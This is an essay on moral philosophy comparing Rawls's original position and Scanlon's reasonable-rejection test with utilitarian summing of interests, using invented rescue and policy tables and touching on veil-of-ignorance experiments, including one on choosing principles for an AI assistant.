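# Rawls's and Scanlon's Contractualist Procedures and the Summing of Interests

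## Adding up what people want, and the contractualist alternative

Contractualism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to principles that people could agree to, or could not reasonably reject. The American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon developed its two best-known forms, and both presented it as an alternative to utilitarianism, which judges acts and institutions by the total well-being they produce. Their dispute with utilitarianism also matters for artificial intelligence. Suppose someone instructs an AI to do what is morally right, and what is right depends on what people want, value or would accept. Must the AI add up these attitudes, or can it build principles from them in another way?

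In "Contractualism and utilitarianism", published in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Scanlon explained why adding up well-being can seem the only respectable approach. Hardly anyone doubts that people can be better or worse off, or that this matters. Other kinds of moral facts are harder to make sense of, so facts about individual well-being can seem to be the only basic ones. If no person counts for more than another, and all that matters about each is how much better or worse off they become, it seems to follow that the goal is the largest total. Scanlon grants the appeal of this reasoning but explains the importance of well-being differently. On his account, a person's well-being matters because that person could reasonably reject any form of argument that gave it no weight. This leaves open how to weigh one person's well-being against another's.

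AI alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in line with people's values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) survey the field in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and find that its applied techniques typically pool the preferences of many individuals. They would rather have people negotiate the standards that each kind of system should follow, and they list contractualist methods among the alternatives.

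### A sum and a vote

Preference aggregation uses a rule to turn people's rankings or utilities (numbers for how well an option turns out for a person) into one collective ranking or choice. It belongs to social choice theory, which List describes in *Social Choice Theory* as the study of collective decision procedures.

The following figures are invented so that such rules can be compared on the same cases. Well-being runs from 0 to 100, and everyone starts at 100. A person loses 100 points by dying, 40 by becoming paraplegic, 5 by losing a finger and 0.01 by having a headache. What a person has at stake gives the chooser a reason to help, which philosophers call the person's claim. Here, a claim's strength is the number of points the person stands to lose. Some accounts, including one that *On Limited Aggregation* reports, also treat a claim as stronger when the person would otherwise be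 worse off. With everyone starting at 100, the two measures agree, because whoever stands to lose most would also end up lowest.

A rescuer can save one person from death or three others from paraplegia, but not both. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures the utilitarian method as a matrix with a row for each available act and a column for each individual. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the act with the largest total.

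| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save person 1 from death | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 280 |
| Save the others from paraplegia | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Summing favours the three by 20 points, because their combined loss is 120 and the one person's is 100. A majority vote gives the same result, three to one, if each person votes for the option that is better for them. Without person 4, the two methods give different results. The totals become 220 for saving person 1 and 200 for saving the other two, so summing favours person 1, while the vote favours the other two by two to one. The vote would be the same even if those two faced only headaches.

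A vote ignores the stakes because it counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. Summing requires the size of each person's gain or loss, measured in the same unit for everyone. The total is W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Adding a constant to one person's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, but changing one person's unit can reverse it. If person 1's points are really worth twice as much as everyone else's, that person's death is a loss of 200, and three paraplegias totaling 120 no longer outweigh it. So an AI that sums has to find out how one person's loss compares with another's, which a ballot doesn't record.

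Summing also discards most of this information after using it. A total of 300 for four people could mean one dead and three unharmed, as in the table, or everyone at 75. Sen and Williams complain that persons then count as individuals no more than separate petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petroleum consumption. Nozick takes the point further with an imaginary "utility monster" that gains enormously more from every sacrifice than the victims lose. Maximizing the total would require everyone else to give up everything to feed it.

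### What a contractualist procedure takes in and returns

Rawls's procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, a revised edition of the 1971 book) is an imagined choice called the original position. Equal, rational people who want to advance their own interests choose from a list of rival principles. A veil of ignorance hides from them their class, talents and strength, and even their own idea of a good life. Since nobody can tailor a principle to their own case, what they agree on is fair. The principles they choose apply to the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, and would allow social and economic inequalities only where these benefit everyone, the least advantaged in particular. Part of his case rests on maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst-off person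 fares best. He did not design the principles for rescues. In the first edition, Rawls says that the principles do not cover someone deciding how to allot goods to needy people known to them, so any verdict on the four people above extends his theory beyond its stated scope.

Scanlon's test has no veil of ignorance. The people a proposed principle would affect know their own situations, and they share a wish to find principles that others with the same wish could not reasonably reject. Judging the principle means considering what each person would have to bear under it and what others would have to bear under the alternatives. An act is wrong if every principle permitting it could be reasonably rejected. Scanlon framed the test in terms of rejection because some saintly people might reasonably accept a severe hardship for the good of all, and their willingness would not show that anyone could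 demand it of them. His 1998 restatement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is almost the same but replaces "system of rules" with "set of principles".

To illustrate the test, Scanlon supposes that arrangement A has the highest average well-being but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off, while under arrangement E nobody's position is nearly so bad. The Losers have a complaint against A. To answer it, one must identify someone who would lose a benefit under E, and ask whether it is unreasonable for the Losers to refuse to be so badly off for the sake of that person's benefit. The higher average does not settle the matter, since it might come from a great many people each doing very slightly better. Scanlon calls this way of arguing non-aggregative. It compares the gains and losses of individuals. The rule that only single persons' complaints count was later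 named the individualist restriction.

Both procedures limit which wants count. Adding up what people want means including the pleasure that some people take in seeing others less free, weighted by its intensity. For Rawls, that pleasure has no claim, because it requires breaching a principle that those who feel it would have accepted in the original position. Scanlon similarly separates what a person rationally desires from the narrower range of interests that others must take into account. An AI following either procedure would therefore need some account of which interests count, and could not derive one from a record of people's preferences.

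People choosing principles might still choose to sum interests. Rawls admits this before he begins his main argument, and Scanlon allows that utilitarian rules might turn out to be the ones nobody could reasonably reject, though he doubts it. But contractualism rules out from the start the idea that the sum itself makes an act right, so anyone defending summing would have to show that people could agree to it.

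### Nobody experiences the total

It is ordinary prudence for a person to weigh gains and losses within their own life. Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache both suffers the discomfort and gets the benefit. Rawls thinks that the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to apply this reasoning to society as a whole. In this argument, an imagined impartial spectator feels everyone's desires as if they were the spectator's own, arranges them into one system and satisfies as much of it as possible. The spectator can then offset one person's loss with another's gain, just as a single person offsets their own losses with their own gains.

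But no such spectator exists to enjoy the result. If the rescuer saves the three, person 1 loses 100 points and three people are spared 40 each, but nobody is spared 120. Rawls concludes, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) quotes Nozick's version, which concerns people used for a greater good. Such a person gets nothing to balance the sacrifice, and "his is the only life he has".

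Utilitarians answer that counting everyone equally is already a way of respecting each person. Chappell and Meissner cite R. M. Hare, for whom equal concern for people simply means giving equal weight to their interests. Person 1 has only one life, and so does each of the others. If a sacrifice were acceptable only when the person making it got something back, anyone could veto almost any policy that went against them, including taxes on high incomes. They also cite the philosopher David Brink, who points out that Rawls's own principles often require sacrifices from the wealthy without compensation. Weighing one person's gain against another's also doesn't require a giant social person who enjoys both. According to a reply in *Reading Nozick* (1981), it is enough to believe, as most people do, that a benefit to ten people is better than the same benefit to one.

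Chappell and Meissner also take up the worry that adding up interests makes people replaceable, like banknotes. They imagine a rescuer with two poison victims and enough antidote for one. The total is the same whichever victim is saved, but they think a utilitarian need not be indifferent. Each victim's happiness can be a distinct good, so that the rescuer is torn between the two and regrets the death of the one left behind. Similarly, an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others still mourns the lost painting.

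These replies seem to me-

et the charge that utilitarians overlook the difference between one person and another. They leave a narrower question open: whether the claims of different people can combine so that together they outweigh another claim, which philosophers call interpersonal aggregation. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, denies that the separateness of persons is a reason to reject it. A contractualist can put the case differently, in terms of justification. To person 1 the rescuer can point to somebody who would lose the use of their legs, and then to another, and another, but never to anybody who would lose 120 points.

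### Three paraplegias and ten thousand headaches

Summing implies that any harm, however slight, outweighs a death if enough people suffer it. This troubles even people who do not object to the table above.

| Harm to each person | Points lost | Smallest number that outweighs one death |
|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia | 40 | 3 (total 120) |
| Lost finger | 5 | 21 (total 105) |
| Headache | 0.01 | 10,001 (total 100.01) |

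Many people accept the first row, or something like it, and reject the last. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, reports a similar pair of beliefs: that one should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than a single person from death, and that one should save a person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. His first case involves a large number, whereas three is just the point at which the invented figures begin to favour the larger group, so someone who hesitates to favour three people may still be willing to favour three hundred.

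Paraplegia is treated differently from a headache because it changes a whole life, and a person facing it can ask for help even when a stranger's life is at stake. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, turns this thought into a test, on which one should count a claim only if one could sympathize with its holder's desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. It is easy to sympathize with someone who wants to keep the use of their legs, but very hard to sympathize with someone who would let another person die to be rid of a headache. If no single headache counts against a death, ten thousand headaches together don't count against it either. Mann (2026) describes the headache claim as so much weaker than the claim to life that it is irrelevant to it. A relevance threshold sets how strong a claim must be to count.

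Utilitarians distrust the intuition. Chappell and Meissner argue that people cannot really grasp large numbers and react to a million much as they do to a billion. This argument is weaker for 10,001 people, a crowd that would fit in a modest stadium. A utilitarian can reply that a headache should count for less than 0.01 points. If it counted for a millionth of a point, it would take 100,000,001 headaches to outweigh the death, and intuition may well be unreliable at that size. Giving extra weight to the worse off, as Derek Parfit proposed, raises the threshold but does not remove it. If the dying person's loss is multiplied by ten, 100,001 headaches at 0.01 points each still outweigh it.

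Parfit had a more direct argument, which Chappell and Meissner retell. Suppose it is always better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute. A year is about half a million minutes. If a community of just over a million people applies this principle once for each member, everyone gains a year. If everyone else had received the minute each time, everyone would have gained about two years. Chappell and Meissner infer that the minutes are also the better choice in a single case, because the value of each choice does not depend on the others. Someone moved by the separateness of persons can reject that inference. In the repeated case each person lives the two extra years, whereas in the single case the total is spread across people who each gain only a minute, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

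The same thought is a problem for those who would add up the paraplegias but not the headaches. Nobody suffers 100.01 points of headache or 120 points of paraplegia, and if that rules out the first sum, it also rules out the second. A procedure that compares only single complaints would then require saving one person from death however many others lost the use of their legs.

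## Choosing principles without knowing who you will be

Rawls asks which principles people would agree on if none of them knew which person they would turn out to be, rather than asking them to compare their complaints about a principle. The answer depends on who is choosing, what they know, what they want, which options they have and what rule they use to choose. For several of these, Rawls could have made a different assumption and arrived at a form of utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues that he should have.

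### Who chooses, and what they know

Rawls calls the imagined choosers "the parties" and describes them as rational and mutually disinterested, meaning that they take no interest in one another's interests. They need not be selfish, since a party may care deeply about a family, a religion or a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls compares the parties to trustees in his later writings. A trustee would be failing at the job if they gave up a client's money because somebody else's client needed it more.

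Rawls could have made the parties benevolent instead. But if each of them cared equally about everyone, a single impartial spectator could make the choice, and Rawls had criticized that route to summing interests. If they cared somewhat less about others than about themselves, Rawls would have to specify how much less, and it is hard to see what would justify choosing a half or a fifth. Ignorance makes benevolence unnecessary, because a party who might turn out to be anyone has to consider how a principle would treat everyone.

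Rawls thinks that parties who do not know who they will be would have little use for summing interests. Someone who wants to protect their own prospects has no reason to accept a lasting loss merely because other people's gains add up to more. This argument would be enough if the parties knew who would bear the loss. But they do not know this, so summing offers each of them a chance of gaining as well as a risk of losing, and rational people sometimes take such gambles.

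The veil of ignorance hides the parties' class, race, sex, talents and convictions, as well as the wealth and history of their society. They keep their general knowledge of subjects such as economics and psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the social contract of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, which has no veil, to explain why people's positions should be hidden. Locke's parties know whether they own property. He assumes that women, and men without enough property, would give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of government. Rawls thinks this contract is unfair because the rich and powerful can use their stronger position to extract such terms.

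The chooser behind Harsanyi's thinner veil knows how everyone lives and what everyone wants, but not which of these people they will be. This knowledge helps because it is hard to judge what would be good for people without knowing what they want. In Harsanyi's example, a dormitory serves a lot of fish. Whether this is fair depends on whether the students like fish, not on the judge's own tastes. Rawls hides people's wants from the chooser because unjust institutions help to form them. In a racially segregated society, many people may want segregation to continue, and a chooser behind a thin veil would count that preference along with the rest.

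### What they want, and what they can choose

The parties do not know their own aims, so they need some other way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Some critics think this ignorance makes a rational choice impossible. Rawls's answer is a list of primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The parties want more of these goods rather than less, and do not envy anyone who has more.

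People with the same primary goods can still differ greatly in well-being, which is a reason to measure well-being directly. A paraplegic person, for example, may need more income than others to live equally well. But it is much easier to find out what people own and are free to do than how satisfied they are. Harsanyi believes people can compare one another's satisfaction well enough, though he acknowledges that Rawls's approach depends less on such comparisons.

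The parties choose from a given list of principles drawn from the history of philosophy, comparing them in pairs until they unanimously agree on one entry. The list includes two versions of utilitarianism, one that maximizes total well-being and one that maximizes average well-being. These give the same ranking as long as the population stays the same size. The list also includes perfectionism, which promotes human excellence, and various mixtures of principles.

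Rawls's own entry on the list puts the equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, ahead of everything else, so no amount of extra income can make up for losing one. Fair equality of opportunity comes next. The difference principle comes last and requires that economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This kind of argument can show only that Rawls's principles are better than the others on the list, so the choice of alternatives matters.

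### Three policies and three rules

Suppose a society has three positions, each held by the same number of people, and must choose one of three policies. The figures are invented and use the same well-being scale as the rescue cases.

| | Worst position | Middle position | Best position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Policy Y | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Policy Z | 25 | 50 | 60 | 45 |

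A party who assumes an equal chance of landing in each position and wants the highest expected well-being will choose X. With n people, the expected well-being under a policy is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the total divided by the number of people. So for a fixed population, this party ranks policies by total well-being, even though they care only about their own prospects.

Maximin favours Y, because 30 is the highest of the three worst positions. If another policy gave 30, 45 and 46, it would tie with Y under maximin. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst positions, here 45 against 40, and so on up the scale until the tie is broken or no positions remain. Another rule sets a floor and chooses the policy with the highest average among those that keep everyone above it. With a floor of 20, this rule selects Z.

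Maximin can be a rule for choosing under uncertainty or a standard of fair distribution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that these are "two very different things" and defends the standard of distribution without relying on the rule for choice. Someone can believe that a society owes special concern to its worst-off members without being averse to risk. Part of the argument in *A Theory of Justice*, however, does rely on the rule for choice.

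### When to plan for the worst

Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad rule. Given a choice between a gamble that pays either nothing or 100 dollars and one that pays either a cent or a dollar, maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is a cent better. He thinks the rule makes sense only in unusual circumstances. The chooser must have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. The cautious option must guarantee something the chooser can live with, so that anything beyond it matters comparatively little. And the other options must carry a risk of outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

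Whether the choice between X and Y is like this depends on what the points stand for. If someone at 10 has no freedom of worship and too little to eat, while someone at 30 has secure rights and a decent income, the case for Y is strong. If life at 10 is modest but tolerable and life at 90 is splendid, the case is much weaker, although the figures are the same. Rawls's most persuasive example is liberty of conscience. He argues that anyone who would risk the right to practise their religion for the prospect of other benefits does not take religious conviction seriously. Even people who enjoy risk have reason to be careful here, because in a repressive society they might never get the chance to take the risks they enjoy.

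Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role, and that the guaranteed minimum and the unacceptable alternatives matter most. The argument therefore no longer fails if the parties have some idea of the odds, but it also proves less. If life at 25 is decent too, policy Z has no unacceptable outcome, and the parties have no reason of this kind to prefer Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that maximin is not a rational strategy when the rival principle guarantees basic liberties, equal opportunities and a social minimum. Rawls uses maximin mainly to defend the equal liberties and fair opportunity, and needs other arguments for the difference principle.

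### A promise to live with the result

The parties' agreement is permanent, so nobody can reopen it after learning that they are among the worst off. They must also agree in good faith, so they cannot accept a principle that they expect to resent or evade. Rawls calls these pressures the strains of commitment.

Under X, a person at 10 would have to willingly support an arrangement that keeps them there so that others can reach 90. Rawls doubts that many people could do this. Because the principles are public, the person would also know why they were at the bottom, which could damage their self-respect. A person at 30 under Y can at least see that either of the other policies would have put somebody lower.

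Utilitarians reply that people have accepted severe limits on their lives for religious reasons for centuries, and that a suitable upbringing might teach them to make sacrifices for the general welfare. Some utilitarians, following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, doubt that ordinary citizens need to know the principle behind their laws. The people who would do best under X also have reason to resent Y, since under Y they give up 40 points so that the worst off can gain 20. Harsanyi uses this kind of complaint to turn Rawls's argument around: if giving priority to the worst off cost someone a life-saving drug or a much-desired education, that person could reproach the ancestor who had voted for it. Losing a life-saving drug is hard to accept, but falling from 90 to 50 is easier to accept if life at 50 is still good, so here too much depends on where an acceptable life begins.

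### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his version of the veil in 1953, four years before Rawls's first paper on the idea. Harsanyi wanted to separate moral judgments from personal preferences. A rich man who favours capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he would have to choose as if he had an equal chance of taking the place of any member of society. If he also maximizes his expected utility, he will choose the society with the highest average utility.

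Harsanyi thinks maximin is plainly irrational. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the tedious job, however small the risk and however much the person wants to go to Chicago. Someone who always followed maximin could never cross a street. Rawls can accept these examples, since he does not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions.

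Harsanyi's examples about justice are harder to set aside. In one, a society can spend its spare resources on either lessons in higher mathematics for a gifted and eager student or training that would slightly benefit a person with a severe intellectual disability. Suppose the lessons would raise the student from 70 points to 90, while the training would raise the other person from 20 to 21. The total is 110 with the lessons and 91 with the training. The difference principle nevertheless favours the training, and would even if the lessons could help a thousand students.

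Another of Harsanyi's examples is less convincing. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. But whoever goes without the drug will die, so the worst outcome is the same either way. Leximin would then favour the healthy patient, who has far more to gain. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the cancer patient counts as worse off no matter who gets the drug.

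Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi answered that governments face the same choices when they allocate care or schooling to hundreds of thousands of people, and asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two sets of moral principles. Rawls could say that his distinction concerns basic institutions, not numbers. But a country's health and education systems affect people's whole lives, so it is hard to see how he could exempt them from maximin.

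Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about probabilities. Rawls accepts that someone who had to assign probabilities in complete ignorance could reasonably make them equal, but he objects to assigning any without evidence, particularly when the parties will have to justify their choice to their descendants. Harsanyi thinks nobody can avoid assigning probabilities. Suppose someone offers you, at no cost, a choice between two bets, one paying 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and the other paying the same if the candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both. Taking the first means treating the chance of a win as at least one half, and taking the second means treating it as at most one half.

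By the same reasoning, Harsanyi argues, a party who follows maximin is acting as if the worst position were certain, or nearly so. Choosing Y over X requires a less extreme estimate. If p is the chance of landing in the worst position and the other two positions are equally likely, the expected value is 10p + 70(1 − p) for X and 30p + 45(1 − p) for Y. Y is better only if p is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). With three equally large groups, a party has no reason to think the chance is that high.

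A party can refuse X because life at 10 would be intolerable, without thinking such a life likely. Harsanyi answers that economists estimate a person's utilities from the risks the person is willing to take, so an outcome that people would go to great lengths to avoid should already have a very low figure. If the worst position under X is a disaster, its figure might be −40 instead of 10. The average for X would then be about 33, against 40 for Y, so a utilitarian would also prefer Y.

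Something similar happens if the figures in the table are incomes and each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their well-being. The policy with the larger product of incomes then has the higher average well-being, so Y again beats X (30 × 40 × 50 = 60,000, while 10 × 50 × 90 = 45,000). Harsanyi expects the two theories to agree in most situations. Rawls objects that utilities estimated in this way reflect people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral importance. Harsanyi replies that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 does so because the larger sum matters so much to them.

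In a footnote, Harsanyi also interprets his equal chances as expressing the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the parties have evidence about probabilities. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the whole disagreement is about moral ideals and that philosophers often mistake it for a technical dispute over decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view. Moehler seems right, because giving someone an equal chance of being each person is another way of adding up everyone's interests with equal weights. Anyone who doubts that interests should be added will therefore also doubt that the parties should reason from equal chances.

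### What people choose behind a veil

Experimenters have imitated the veil by asking people to choose before they know which position they will occupy. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey (1987), in *Choices of Principles of Distributive Justice in Experimental Groups*, had small groups of students discuss several principles for distributing income and agree on one. The groups tended to favour maximizing average income with a guaranteed floor, the rule that selects Z. Fewer than 5 per cent of the participants preferred raising the lowest income as far as possible.

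In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered a dilemma as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people involved, then responded to the ordinary version. This made them more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and more likely to give money to the more effective of two charities.

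In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density. The other three members were computer bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

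| Study | People recruited | Distinctive feature | Odds of helping the worst off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

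The figure for the first study is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, and the two largest studies suggest a smaller effect. After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen to maximize the harvest and would now lose by it. Of these, 29 per cent repeated their choice if they had first chosen behind the veil, and 33 per cent if they had known their field.

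Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness, not merely act cautiously. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. They also cite an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), whose participants gave more priority to the worst off when their choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

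This conclusion calls for caution. Participants explained their choices after making them, and anyone who had just chosen to help the most disadvantaged would naturally mention fairness. The veil also increased support for the worst off when participants knew that the others were bots, to whom nobody owes fair treatment. And since the effect on choices was not significant when the principles had neutral labels, the wording may have caused part of it.

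The three sets of experiments probably got different results because they offered different options, and the same person could consistently choose as participants did in all three. Frohlich and his colleagues let people combine a floor with a high average, and people took that option. Weidinger and colleagues offered only the two extremes. In the life-and-death dilemmas that Huang and her colleagues used, somebody dies whatever the participant chooses, so maximin doesn't favor any option, and saving more people gives each person a better chance of surviving.

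None of the experiments comes close to the original position. The participants knew their own tastes and convictions, and they were not choosing terms they would live under for their whole lives. Rawls's case for maximin also depends on the risk of outcomes that people could hardly accept. Participants in the studies by Weidinger and colleagues faced no such risk, since they were playing an online game about trees in which the largest bonus for harvesting was £1.50.

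### One chooser or many

Rawls's case against summing depends on his claim that nobody could agree in good faith to occupy certain positions for life. This claim can justify a minimum for everyone, but it gives no reason against adding up gains and losses above that minimum. The veil and the chooser's self-interest do not by themselves prevent summing, since Harsanyi's chooser is also self-interested and behind a veil. Refusing to assign probabilities blocks Harsanyi's calculation, but ignorance alone is no reason to plan for the worst. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* similarly concludes that the argument for maximin is not compelling, but that the sum is only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximize.

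The philosophers Jean Hampton and David Gauthier raise a different objection, that the choice requires no contract. The parties have the same information and motives, so whatever persuades one will persuade them all, and one rational person could make the choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a contract need not involve bargaining. When people marry or found a state, they exchange commitments, and each person commits only if the others do too.

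This shows how identical parties can make an agreement, but it does not give anyone a separate complaint. A party considering X weighs the prospect of being at 10 against the prospect of being at 90, which is close to the single-life reasoning that Rawls criticized in utilitarians. The strains of commitment partly correct this by requiring the party to ask, for each position, whether the person living in it could accept it. Even so, the person at 10 never addresses the person at 90, as happens in Scanlon's test, where both know who they are.

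## Testing a principle by the strongest individual complaint

Using Scanlon's test to find out whether an act is wrong takes five steps:

1. State a principle that would permit the act.
2. List the standpoints it would create, meaning the positions people would find themselves in if everyone accepted it.
3. State the complaint that a person in each standpoint could make against it.
4. Do the same for the alternative principles.
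5. Compare the strongest complaint against the principle with the strongest complaint against each alternative.

If one person's complaint against a principle is stronger than anybody's complaint against some alternative, that person can reasonably reject the principle. People with weaker complaints cannot reasonably reject it, because a reasonable person gives way when every alternative would burden somebody else more. An act is wrong if people can reasonably reject every principle that would permit it.

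### Principles and standpoints

The test applies to principles rather than single acts, so it takes in more people than those present on one occasion. Van Gils explains in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (2019) that Scanlon also considers people whom a principle may never directly affect. Someone who lives in a desert and has a duty to feed passing strangers must keep extra food in the house, even if no stranger ever comes. Similarly, privacy requires some assurance that others will not go through one's files, and it is not enough that nobody happens to be doing so. The standpoints in a rescue therefore include those of potential rescuers, who must stand ready to help.

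Scanlon judges one principle at a time while holding the others fixed. Brad Hooker objects that each principle in a set may be the best one to combine with the others, even though a completely different set would be far better. Van Gils agrees with Hooker that contractualists should judge whole sets. Scanlon calls the number of valid principles "indefinite", which may mean infinite. Judging whole sets would then be impossible, so van Gils thinks Scanlon should give up that idea. The dispute makes little difference to the rescue cases, where the rival principles differ only in whom the rescuer should save.

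### Personal, generic and individual reasons

A reason must meet three conditions to count as a complaint. One is that it must be personal, meaning that it concerns what happens to someone or how a principle treats them. The value of the Grand Canyon is not a complaint, although a person who would lose the chance to visit it may have one. Scanlon doesn't deny that such things have value or that people have reason to protect them. He also thinks failing to respond to the pain of animals is a moral fault. But he presents his theory as covering only one part of morality, which he calls "what we owe to each other".

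Personal reasons need not be about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a lawn that will survive if at least 90 per cent of people keep off it. A principle that let only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass would burden everyone else no more than one that kept everybody off. The others could still object, because the principle treats race as a reason to give some people a benefit.

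Counting only personal complaints has a drawback, which Parfit illustrates in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* with a choice between two energy policies. One is slightly better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The choice also affects who has children with whom, and when, so those later people would never have existed under the other policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, and they have no personal complaint. Parfit concludes that Scanlon should also let people reject a principle because it makes things go worse.

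Complaints must also be generic, meaning that they rest on reasons people have because of their position, not on anyone's unusual tastes. In *Contractualism as Restricted Constructivism*, Suikkanen (2017) takes examples of burdens from Scanlon, including bodily injury, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, and having no room for one's own projects, family or friends. A football fan who would sooner lose a finger than miss a goal has no stronger complaint about a lost broadcast than any other viewer. The requirement leaves some room for judgment about how finely to divide positions. For example, a pianist who loses a finger loses a livelihood, so one could treat people who work with their hands as occupying a separate position.

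Lastly, complaints have to be individual, so nobody can cite the number of others who would suffer the same loss. This individualist restriction separates the test from summing, because with only the other two restrictions, one could still add up everybody's personal and generic complaints.

### Jones in the transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known example, from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, is an accident at a television station. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes the passage. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait.

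Suppose that an hour of shocks is as bad as losing a finger (5 points), that missing fifteen minutes of the match is as bad as a headache (0.01 points), and that two million people are watching.

| Principle | Who has a complaint | Strength of each complaint | Sum of complaints | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue Jones now | 2,000,000 viewers | 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.01 |
| Wait for the match to end | Jones | 5 | 5 | 5 |

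Summing favours waiting once there are 501 viewers. With two million, their combined loss equals that of two hundred deaths. Scanlon's test favours rescuing Jones however many people are watching, because his complaint is five hundred times as strong as any single viewer's. *What We Owe to Many* (Suikkanen 2004) has a version with billions of viewers and a thirty-minute interruption, but the result is the same.

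Not everyone shares Scanlon's reaction to the case. Bertram doubts that the case appeals to a commonly held moral conviction, and one reader of his blog suggests that something other than numbers may explain the reaction. Rescuing Jones prevents a harm, while the viewers would only miss a pleasure, and many people think preventing harm matters more. But if turning off the transmitter gave each viewer a mild headache, both sides would face a harm, and leaving Jones where he is would still seem wrong to many people. The distinction between harms and benefits may therefore strengthen the reaction, but it probably doesn't fully explain it.

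Other theories can also support rescuing Jones. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of them would argue for a rule that protects him. The example therefore counts against adding up the stakes on each occasion, but it doesn't show that contractualism is the best alternative.

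The test forbids adding up losses across people, but not within one person's life. Suppose such accidents happened so often that always rescuing the technician would interrupt every viewer a thousand times over a lifetime. If these losses add up, each viewer would lose 10 points, while each technician stood to lose 5. Any viewer could then object to the rescue principle on their own behalf.

### One death against any number of paraplegias

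A rescuer who can save either one person (person 1) from death or three others from paraplegia faces a harder choice, because everyone has a great deal at stake. If the rescuer saves person 1, each of the others has a complaint of 40, but if the rescuer saves the others, person 1 has a complaint of 100. The test requires the rescuer to save person 1, because the strongest complaint is then 40 rather than 100.

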